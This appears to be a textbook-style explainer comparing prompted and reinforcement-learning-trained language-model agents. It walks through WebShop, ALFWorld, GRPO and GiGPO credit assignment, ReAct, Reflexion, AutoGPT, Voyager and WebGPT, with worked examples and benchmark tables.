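# Prompted and trained AI agents: from tool-using designs to reinforcement learning

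## Two ways to turn a language model into an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Sampling one token after another produces text, which is the model's only output, so it cannot open a web page or run a program by itself. An AI agent is a language model connected in a loop to something it can act on. The model writes an action, a program around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next action, until the task ends. Such agents fix software, research questions on the web and operate office applications.

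Developers can turn a language model into an agent in two ways. The first is to supply instructions, tools and control code without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how it responds. The second is to change the weights by letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding success. Many agents combine the two.

### One purchase, step by step

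*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 written shopping requests. One request asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts on a search page, where it can only type a query, and the store returns a page of results. The agent reads the titles, clicks a product and reads its page. It may open the detailed description and go back before it picks the colour and clicks "Buy".

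Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt, and the store then computes a score between 0 and 1. The agent gets no points for anything it does before that click. The sneaker request sets four conditions: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and one price limit. The score is the share of these conditions that the product meets, multiplied by a factor that drops if the agent bought the wrong type of product. A waterproof black-and-blue pair at 80 dollars with hard soles would score 0.75.

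The store is the agent's environment. One complete attempt, with all its actions and observations, is called a rollout (or trajectory). The program that scores it is called a verifier.

### What the harness decides and what the weights decide

The program around the model is the harness, also known as a scaffold. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, reduce the whole construction to one line: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give a more exact definition, in which a harness consists of three procedures. $C$ builds the context, meaning the text the model sees at this turn. $U$ executes the model's action, collects the observation and updates the state of the task. $T$ decides when to stop. Until $T$ calls a halt, the agent repeats

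$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at turn $t$, $c_t$ the context, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation. Only the middle term involves the weights, $\theta$. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the policy: the probabilities that the model, with those weights, gives to each possible action in a given context.

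In the shop, the harness determines whether the model receives the raw web page or a stripped-down version, how many earlier pages stay in its context, and how many clicks the agent may make. The weights determine which query the agent writes, which sneaker it opens, and whether it keeps looking.

The harness matters more than readers of benchmark tables might expect. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks with three repetitions, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes, and no harness was best across all models and tasks. The exact share depends on the models compared, and including one far stronger model would increase the share explained by the model. Still, an agent's score depends on both the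 model and the harness, so researchers can attribute a gain to training only if they hold the harness fixed.

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, make a related distinction between pipeline-based and model-native agents. In a pipeline-based agent, handwritten logic controls the model, so the final action is $a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$. A pipeline for the shop might require three queries, collect the top ten results of each, ask the model to rate every product and buy the one with the highest rating. In a model-native agent, planning, tool use and memory are built into the weights, which the paper writes as $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$, meaning that the agent is the model's policy. Such an agent receives the page and the buttons, and the model determines the order of steps.

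That identity is an idealisation, because something must still execute the clicks and assemble the context. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a harness that provides the core loop and execution logic for all of the company's Codex products. The distinction between pipeline and native agents also does not match the one between prompting and training exactly. A developer can put a model with no agent training in a very thin harness, or train a model to work inside an elaborate one.

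### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement

A prompted agent gets its behaviour from its prompt and harness, without any training of the model's weights for the agent task. It works immediately on any model that can follow the instructions, even a commercial one whose weights are secret, because the developer only needs to send and receive text. The developer can add a tool by adding a paragraph to the prompt. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as flexible and cheap to deploy, but with high latency, high token costs and brittle performance on complex tasks with many steps.

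Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate recorded rollouts. For each recorded action $a_t$ and the preceding history $h_t$, training adjusts the weights to raise $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$. The developer needs recordings and either access to the weights or a provider willing to train them. The WebShop team hired 13 workers and gathered over 1,600 human demonstrations. For longer work, such as writing a research report, Sang and colleagues consider complete human recordings prohibitively expensive. A common substitute is to have a stronger model attempt the tasks and keep only its successful rollouts.

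*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) argues that imitation has another weakness, because the agent copies fixed patterns of tool use and lacks the flexibility to recover from errors it did not see in the recordings. This is presumably less of a problem when the recordings include mistakes and their repair, which would teach the agent more than clean successes alone.

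Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts, so it needs no recordings. A verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. RL requires an environment that can run many thousands of times, a score that a program can compute reliably, and, again, access to the model's weights.

### From reward to a change in the weights

Write $\tau$ for a rollout and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. RL looks for the weights that maximise the expected reward,

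$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

which is the average score over all the rollouts that the current weights might produce. Zhang and colleagues state it more generally, as a sum of step rewards in which later steps count for less. With a single reward at the end and no such discount, their formula reduces to this one.

To increase $J$, training follows its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the average fastest:

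$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(R(\tau) - b\right)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

To apply the formula, the trainer samples some rollouts and shifts the weights to make each rollout's actions more probable if its reward exceeded a baseline $b$, or less probable if it fell short. The shift is proportional to the difference. The formula doesn't include the environment's inner workings, so the trainer has to be able to run the shop but doesn't need to know how it ranks search results. The baseline reduces noise. Without it, the update would make the actions in every rollout with a positive reward more probable, including mediocre ones.

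*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, shows that SFT fits the same template. The SFT gradient contains the same log-probability term with a constant weight of 1, and the examples come from a fixed set of recordings. RL samples its examples from the current model and weights them by reward, so it can also push the model away from failed attempts.

The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a very common choice for training agents. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtains its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, which makes it a heavy burden on memory. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same task and compares them with one another:

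$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The result is the advantage of rollout $i$. It replaces $R(\tau) - b$ and applies equally to every token the model wrote in that rollout. The full method also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model.

Suppose the agent attempts the sneaker task 8 times and succeeds twice, and the verifier gives 1 for a perfect purchase and 0 for anything else. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update raises the probability of everything the agent did in the two successes and, less strongly, lowers the probability of what it did in the six failures. A success moves the weights much more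 when successes are rare. If only one of the 8 attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, whereas if seven had succeeded, each would have had an advantage of +0.38.

In the original experiments, GRPO training with 64 sampled answers per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It improved the accuracy of the majority vote over many sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The DeepSeekMath team took this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding to its fundamental abilities. The experiments tested one small model on math problems with single answers, so they do not establish whether the same is true of agents.

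### When every attempt fails

If all 8 rollouts fail, the mean is 0, so every numerator and therefore every advantage is 0, and the group does not change the weights. The same happens if all 8 succeed, though there is then less to learn. For a task that the agent solves with probability $p$, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probabilities of these two outcomes as $(1-p)^G$ and $p^G$.

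At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups of 8 contain both successes and failures. At 2%, about 85% of groups contain no successes ($0.98^8 \approx 0.85$) and are wasted work. Groups of 64 would raise the share with at least one success from about 15% to about 73%, but would require eight times as many rollouts.

*Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40% of the batch had zero advantage in training on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, again with groups of 8. Besides being wasted, these rollouts shrink the update, because it averages over the whole batch. If half the rollouts carry no signal, the step is half as large.

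This is the main reason SFT often comes first, because a model that has imitated some successful rollouts succeeds often enough for RL to learn from its successes. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, tested the order with two Qwen models. They used SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs real open-source software and a test suite checks the repair, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. Each model had 3,200 training tasks per domain, and the recordings for SFT came from a much larger Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

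| Training | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| RL only | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| SFT only | 21.5 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |

On the software tasks, SFT before RL raised the score by 8.5 points over RL alone for the weaker model, which had already had a short round of training on tool formats, and by only 1.5 points for the stronger one. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic, because the stronger model produces fewer groups without a success. The comparison is imperfect because the models that had SFT first also received more computation and learned from a larger model's solutions.

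A further experiment by the same team isolates the cause better. Their method, SPLICE, is ordinary GRPO except in groups where every rollout fails. In those groups, a stronger model takes over at one point in a failed attempt, acts for a limited number of turns and hands control back. If the weaker model then sometimes finishes the task, the stronger model's turns become training examples. SPLICE beat plain GRPO by 2.8 to 9.8 points and beat SFT followed by RL in all four settings. Since SPLICE intervenes only where GRPO has no training signal, the failed groups must have been holding training back.

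### Why many turns are harder than one answer

GRPO was first used on mathematics questions, where the model writes a single answer and a checker grades it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of such an answer at 500 to about 30,000 tokens. An agent's rollout runs from ten to more than a hundred turns and routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. The reward still usually comes only once, at the end.

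Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused the result, and GRPO does little to solve it. It gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if the rollout fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Suppose the shopping agent writes a good query, finds the right sneaker and then forgets to select the colour. The purchase counts as a failure, so the update makes the good query less likely too. Such errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, because good queries appear more often in successes than in failures, but longer rollouts need more attempts for this to happen.

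Zhang proves that when the environment has hidden state, even a close reading of a rollout's text and reward may not show whether an action helped or hurt. The dependable test is to restore the environment to the moment before the action, try an alternative and compare the outcomes. Hou and colleagues could do something close to this on software tasks because a container (an isolated copy of a computer system) can be restored to a saved snapshot, which is generally not possible with a live website.

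Long tasks also complicate training. Everything the agent reads goes into its context, and when the context fills up, the harness has to summarise older turns, which engineers call compaction. In training, this cuts one rollout into several pieces. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* quotes the developers of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, who found that rollouts on the same task broke into different numbers of pieces with widely varying lengths. They therefore stopped comparing rollouts within groups and went back to PPO, which uses a second network. The choice makes sense for the model's intended work, which The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* describes as coding jobs that last hours and take thousands of steps. GRPO may suit tasks of moderate length best.

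Agent rollouts are also harder to run than rollouts for mathematics problems, which need only the model. An agent may edit files or change a database, so each rollout needs its own isolated copy of the environment to keep one attempt from affecting another. On the software tasks of Hou and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 83.7 turns per rollout, so a single group of 8 would take about 670 turns and eight containers. Wolfe cites a team whose training launched 512 containers in parallel at every iteration and eventually crashed the software that managed them. Rollouts also finish at very different times, and a simple set-up has to wait for the slowest one before it can update the weights. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier Zhipu model, describes the usual solution, asynchronous training, in which one part of the system keeps generating rollouts while another updates the weights.

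### A short chronology

Trained web agents came before prompted ones. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) used imitation and RL to train agents to carry out tasks on web pages with keyboard and mouse. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) used just 10 demonstrations to guide the agent's exploration. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a language model trained to search the web. Two months later, *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) returned to plain imitation and RL with up to 400 times as much human data as earlier studies, and concluded that those studies had mainly lacked enough data. WebShop followed in July 2022; its best trained agent completed 29% of requests, against 59% for human experts. Prompting took over only after that, with methods such as ReAct in October 2022, once general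 models had become good enough to act without special training. Hu and colleagues date the prompting phase to 2022 and 2023, the turn to supervised training on tool use to 2023 and 2024, and the rise of RL to 2024 onward. The RL algorithm GRPO appeared in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 later that year and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed that large-scale RL could improve reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 extended it to tool use in April 2025. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, with a computer-use part codenamed "World of Bits 2", a member of the team traced the project back to about 2017, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

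## ReAct and the same tasks after reinforcement learning

When ReAct appeared in October 2022, the best trained agent in the WebShop store completed 29% of shopping requests, while a general language model with one worked example in its prompt completed 40%. By May 2025 the order had reversed. A much smaller model completed 75% after reinforcement learning in the store, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, completed 36%. The same reversal took place in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores.

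### Thoughts between actions

ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting", is a way of prompting an agent. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from an agent that may write only the actions its environment accepts, and let it write thoughts as well. (Shunyu Yao had also led the work on WebShop.) If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted actions and $\mathcal{L}$ the set of all possible texts, the agent now chooses from

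$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

A thought is added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where it can influence the next action. It doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. The agent can use a thought to write down a plan, note which part of the task is finished, or draw a conclusion from a cluttered page.

The model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It learned the format from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. A person made each example by solving a training task and typing their thoughts between the actions. For question answering, the examples had a thought before every action. For longer tasks, they had thoughts only at turning points, and the model determined when to write one.

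*ALFWorld* (2020) simulates a house in text. Its six types of task include putting an object somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. One game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert more than 50 steps. Knowing where people keep things helps, and the text used to train language models contains a lot of this information.

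In one game, the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop. It starts in the middle of a kitchen with a list of the cabinets, drawers, countertops, fridge and sink there. In its first thought, it splits the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on a countertop. In its second, it lists the likely places and decides to check them one by one. It visits six cabinets and three drawers, six of which are closed, and opens none of the closed ones. It sees a knife on the second countertop, thinks that it should take the knife, and does so. It then thinks that the sink comes next, goes there and cleans the knife. After one more thought, it walks to a countertop and puts the knife down. The rollout has 16 actions and five thoughts.

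Yao and colleagues gave the same model the same examples with the thoughts cut out. This agent found the knife sooner, on its second move, but then tried to clean it at a countertop instead of at the sink. The game returned a message that nothing happened. The agent never went to the sink and kept moving between the three countertops, repeating commands that had already failed.

### The specialists that prompting beat

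Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with BUTLER on 134 ALFWorld games. BUTLER was trained by imitation on about 100,000 expert rollouts for each type of task, and its best run solved 37% of the games. Each ReAct prompt contained two worked examples. ReAct solved 71% with the best of six prompts, 57% on average and 48% with the worst. The action-only agent solved 45% at best. With GPT-3 in place of PaLM, ReAct solved 78%.

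In WebShop, ReAct completed 40.0% of 500 test requests when prompted with one example. An imitation agent trained on 1,012 human rollouts completed 29.1%. Further training with an early use of RL, on 10,587 requests, raised the agent's average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100 through partial credit, but its completion rate fell slightly to 28.7%.

The thoughts helped with a request for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips under 50 dollars. The action-only agent clicked the first search result, a strawberry banana product at 85 dollars, and bought it, scoring 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote down why the first two results did not fit, then opened the third, chose the flavour and pack size, and scored 1. Its last thought named a pack of 6, yet it clicked the pack of 16, so the thoughts evidently do not fully determine the actions.

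These results compare model sizes as well as prompting and training, because PaLM was vastly larger than the specialists. The WebShop agent, for example, used two small language models, BART to write queries and BERT to choose clicks. The specialists that prompting beat in the table were also not the strongest trained agents of the time. According to a footnote in the ReAct paper, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks had done much better than BUTLER, but Yao and colleagues left it out because it had trained on all six task types together.

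The ALFWorld examples also gave the agent a lot of help, since the prompt for a cleaning task contained examples of cleaning tasks. One of them puts a clean lettuce on a dining table, and its opening plan is the knife plan with different nouns. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's success in ALFWorld to this similarity between example and task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions, and found the method sensitive even to synonyms in the examples. But the action-only agent had the same examples and did much worse, which is evidence that the thoughts helped. Both findings can be true if a written thought helps mainly by restating, at the right moment, a procedure from the example.

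### What 3,000 rollouts changed

A less-cited experiment in the ReAct paper already favoured training. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The agent could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with answering directly, reasoning before answering (chain of thought), and acting without reasoning.

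When prompted, the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 29.4% with chain of thought. Reasoning errors caused 47% of the ReAct failures the team examined, and a frequent one was getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions, ReAct came last of the four methods. Smaller models had trouble learning both to reason and to act from a handful of examples.

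The team then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 3,000 ReAct rollouts that had ended in a correct answer, and did the same for the other three methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct went from the worst of the four methods to the best. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

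Yao and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that training on answers, with or without reasoning, makes a model memorise facts, some of them wrong, whereas training on rollouts with searches teaches it how to look facts up, which also helps with other questions. Consistent with this, the models trained to answer without searching got worse soon after fine-tuning began, while those that searched kept improving with more training.

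This was supervised fine-tuning on selected successful attempts, without RL, and the team did not repeat it on ALFWorld or WebShop. It still shows that a ranking of methods from prompting can change once the models are trained.

### Reflexion: written self-criticism

A ReAct agent doesn't learn from a failed attempt, because its next attempt starts from the same prompt. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator judges the attempt, a language model uses the rollout and the verdict to write a note on what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, the harness kept the last three notes.

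In one game the agent must examine a mug under a desk lamp. It sees both on desk 1, takes the mug, then goes to desk 2 and tries twice to switch on a lamp that is not there. In its note, the agent recalls that the lamp was on desk 1 and proposes going there first. On the second attempt, it succeeds in three actions.

ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so the evaluator used a simple rule to detect hopeless attempts. It intervened when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 games. Plain ReAct with the same retries stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round.

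The resulting 97% is not comparable with ReAct's 71%, because a game counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The retries also use the same room with the objects in the same places, so a note about the lamp reveals part of the solution.

On WebShop, by contrast, Shinn and colleagues tried 100 requests and stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improvement. In ALFWorld the agent can see the permitted actions in what it observes, but in WebShop it has to think of a different search query, and its notes did not help it find a useful one.

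Self-criticism also needs a reliable way to check whether an answer is correct. GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems unaided and 68% with Reflexion, which ran tests the model had written. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%. The model could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and made harmful changes.

### AutoGPT: self-set subgoals

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user states a goal, and the agent divides it into subtasks and works through them using web searches and files, without waiting for further instructions. AutoGPT quickly became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

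Users soon found that AutoGPT tended to lose track of what it had done and repeat the same subtask endlessly, or to drift away from its goal. It relied on its own feedback, so early errors grew. Each step also required another paid call to the model.

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, measured the design on both tests. On the 134 ALFWorld games, whether it beat an imitation-trained agent depended on the model used. It solved 48.5% with GPT-4, 7.5% with GPT-3.5 and 8.2% with Claude, while the imitation-trained agent solved 30.6%. On 50 WebShop requests, GPT-4 completed 24% and the imitation-trained agent 22.7%, a difference of less than one purchase. GPT-4 ended about a third of its shopping attempts without buying anything.

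Yang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by adding the imitation agent's suggestions to GPT-4's prompt, which it could use or ignore. GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% to 32% on WebShop with five suggestions per step, and from 48.5% to 51.5% on ALFWorld with one suggestion.

### Voyager: a library of skills

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an agent that plays Minecraft and stores what it learns as program code. Minecraft has no fixed goal, and players gather materials to craft better tools, from wood through stone and iron to diamond.

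GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's inventory and surroundings, then writes a program to carry it out. The harness runs the program and returns any errors and game messages, such as a message that two planks are missing. GPT-4 uses this feedback to revise the code. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. If it is, the harness saves the program in the skill library under a short description. If the task is still not done after four rounds of coding, the agent moves on to another. For each new task, the harness retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library, and new code can call them.

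In 160 rounds of prompting in Minecraft, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other prompted agents. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT. ReAct and Reflexion each had three runs and never made one. Voyager reached diamond tools in one run of three. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other agents to Minecraft, which may have put those agents at a disadvantage.

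The library saved time more than it made new things possible. In a fresh world with an empty inventory, Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks in all 12 attempts, taking about 18 to 21 rounds each. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12, taking about 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT had no successes without Voyager's library and four with it. Other parts of the harness mattered more for exploration. Removing the judge cut the number of items found by 73%, and putting tasks in random order cut it by 93%.

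Voyager made errors because its model, GPT-4, was wrong about parts of the game. GPT-4 proposed crafting copper swords, which do not exist, and tried to use cobblestone as fuel. The judge sometimes failed too, for instance when it did not recognise spider string as evidence of a defeated spider.

### How GiGPO assigns credit to single steps

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train agents on ALFWorld and WebShop, two of the tasks used to test ReAct. The paper's method, GiGPO, extends GRPO to improve its weak credit assignment on long tasks.

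Trying alternative actions from every state would take too much compute, so GiGPO uses comparisons that the rollouts already contain. Eight attempts at the same task begin in the same state and often return to the same page or room. GiGPO finds these repeated states, called anchor states, and compares the actions the agent took from each one.

First it gives each action a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

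$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Within the group of actions from one anchor state, the step advantage is

$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{F}$$

where $F$ is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1. GiGPO adds this to the advantage of the whole rollout, $A^E(\tau)$, which it computes as GRPO does:

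$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t)$$

The weight $\omega$ was 1 in all the experiments.

For example, the agent reaches the same page of search results in the shop in two rollouts. In one, it clicks the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it, which earns a reward of 1. In the other, it clicks "Next" and never finds the product. The click on the first item comes one step before the reward, so its return is 0.95. The click on the second item comes three steps before the reward, so its return is $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. The click on "Next" has a return of 0. The mean of the three returns is about 0.60, so with $F = 1$ the step advantages are about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

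The ranking is right, but the mistaken click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. GiGPO accounts for a detour only through the delay it causes. If all eight rollouts succeed, GRPO provides no learning signal, but GiGPO can still favour the shorter routes. If all eight fail, every return is 0 (apart from small penalties for invalid commands), so GiGPO provides hardly any more signal than GRPO. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) proposes addressing that case by reusing the steps of the failed rollouts.

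GiGPO depends on states that match exactly. During ALFWorld training, more than 65% of states recurred. On a noisy live website, two visits may never look identical, and without repeated states GiGPO reduces to GRPO. It adds about half a second of computation to an iteration of roughly six minutes.

### Prompted and trained agents side by side

Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training ran for 150 iterations, each with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 19,200 rollouts. The reward was 10 for complete success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for invalid actions, so partial purchases earned nothing. Two H100 graphics processors were enough for the smaller model and four for the larger. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

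| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompting | 48.0 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting | 60.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompting | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ReAct | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reflexion | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL with PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL with GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL with GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 |
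| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompting | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReAct | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reflexion | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL with PPO | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL with GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL with GiGPO | 90.2 | 75.2 |

ReAct doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld result, and Reflexion nearly tripled it. Every RL method still beat every prompting method on the same model by a wide margin. The gap between training and prompting is larger than the gap between GiGPO and GRPO.

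The smaller model rose from a success rate of 4.1% to 86%, even though it had few useful groups to learn from at first. At 4.1%, at least 70% of groups of eight would contain no success, which leaves at most four or five useful groups per iteration.

The trained agents still follow the ReAct pattern. They are prompted to reason step by step before each action, so RL trained the thoughts along with the actions.

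Prompting can probably achieve more than the table shows. In 2022, ReAct solved 71% of ALFWorld games with PaLM and 78% with GPT-3, both older models than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 60% here. Yao and colleagues included two worked examples of the right type of task in their prompts, whereas Feng and colleagues included none. Feng and colleagues' prompts list the permitted actions but show only the last two steps, so an agent searching a large kitchen cannot see where it looked earlier. A trained agent can adapt to this handicap over thousands of attempts. In ALFWorld, the advantage of RL over good prompting may therefore be closer to 12 points than to 30, though the test games may not have been the same. The gap in WebShop is harder to attribute to the prompts, since ReAct's 40% in 2022 is still far below the trained agent's 75%.

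Researchers still used both tests in 2026, mostly to compare RL methods with each other. *TAPO* (2026) raised GiGPO's WebShop result on the 7-billion-parameter model from 75.2% to 77.9% and its ALFWorld result by 2.8 points. The comparison with prompted frontier models is out of date. *SAPO* (2026), from August, repeats the 2025 table's figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't use it to judge how a 2026 frontier model would do.

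### Practice in the test environment

The trained models were tested on new tasks, but in the same environment they had trained in. ALFWorld's test games use the same six task types and commands as its training games. WebShop's test requests use the same store, search engine and verifier as its training requests. Prompted models, by contrast, were given at most a few examples.

The agents learned more than the layout of particular rooms. *BLPO* (2026) reports GiGPO results separately for ALFWorld tasks that resemble the training tasks and for tasks outside that distribution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% of the similar tasks and 84.8% of the others, while the 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.3% and 92.2%. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents only on the ALFWorld set labelled "seen", so its scores are a weaker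 test of generalisation.

However, even the harder set comes from the same game. In WebShop, the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the 59.6% that human experts scored in 2022, perhaps partly because of practice. Over 19,200 attempts, an agent can learn which search words suit this store's engine and which product options its verifier accepts. That knowledge may not help much in another store. Separating it from general shopping skill would require testing the agent in an environment where it had never trained.

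## Search agents: from WebGPT to deep research

A search agent answers questions by looking things up on the live web or in a fixed collection of documents. Training for the web has to teach an agent how to search, because the next question may lead to pages it has never seen, whereas an agent that practises in one simulated store can memorize that store. WebGPT, the first well-known search agent, was trained because its developers did not expect a language model to know their browser's commands without examples.

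### WebGPT: picking the best of 64 answers

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step, the model read a summary of its situation, including the question and the part of the page in view, and wrote one command. It could search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage. The summary was its only memory of earlier steps. Once browsing ended, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer using the quoted passages as references.

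The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and no program can check such answers. The team therefore showed people pairs of the model's answers, collected about 21,500 of their judgments, and trained a reward model to predict them. It gives each answer a score $r$, scaled so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

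A lead of one point means that people should prefer the answer about 73% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues used this score as the reward at the end of each RL attempt, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model. As an alternative to RL, they used it for best-of-64, which did not change the weights. The imitation model produced 64 answers to the same question, and the harness kept the one with the highest score.

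For the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred the RL model's answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Converted to points with the formula above, these are leads of about 0.75 and 0.32. Applying best-of-64 to the RL model added little further benefit. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

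The team suggested several reasons why sampling worked better than RL. With 64 attempts, the agent can visit many more websites and judge what it found in hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from imitation models, with and without best-of-n selection, which may have made its errors easier for RL to exploit. But best-of-64 requires 64 attempts for every question, whereas RL requires extra compute only once, during training. When the agent could make only one attempt, RL helped.

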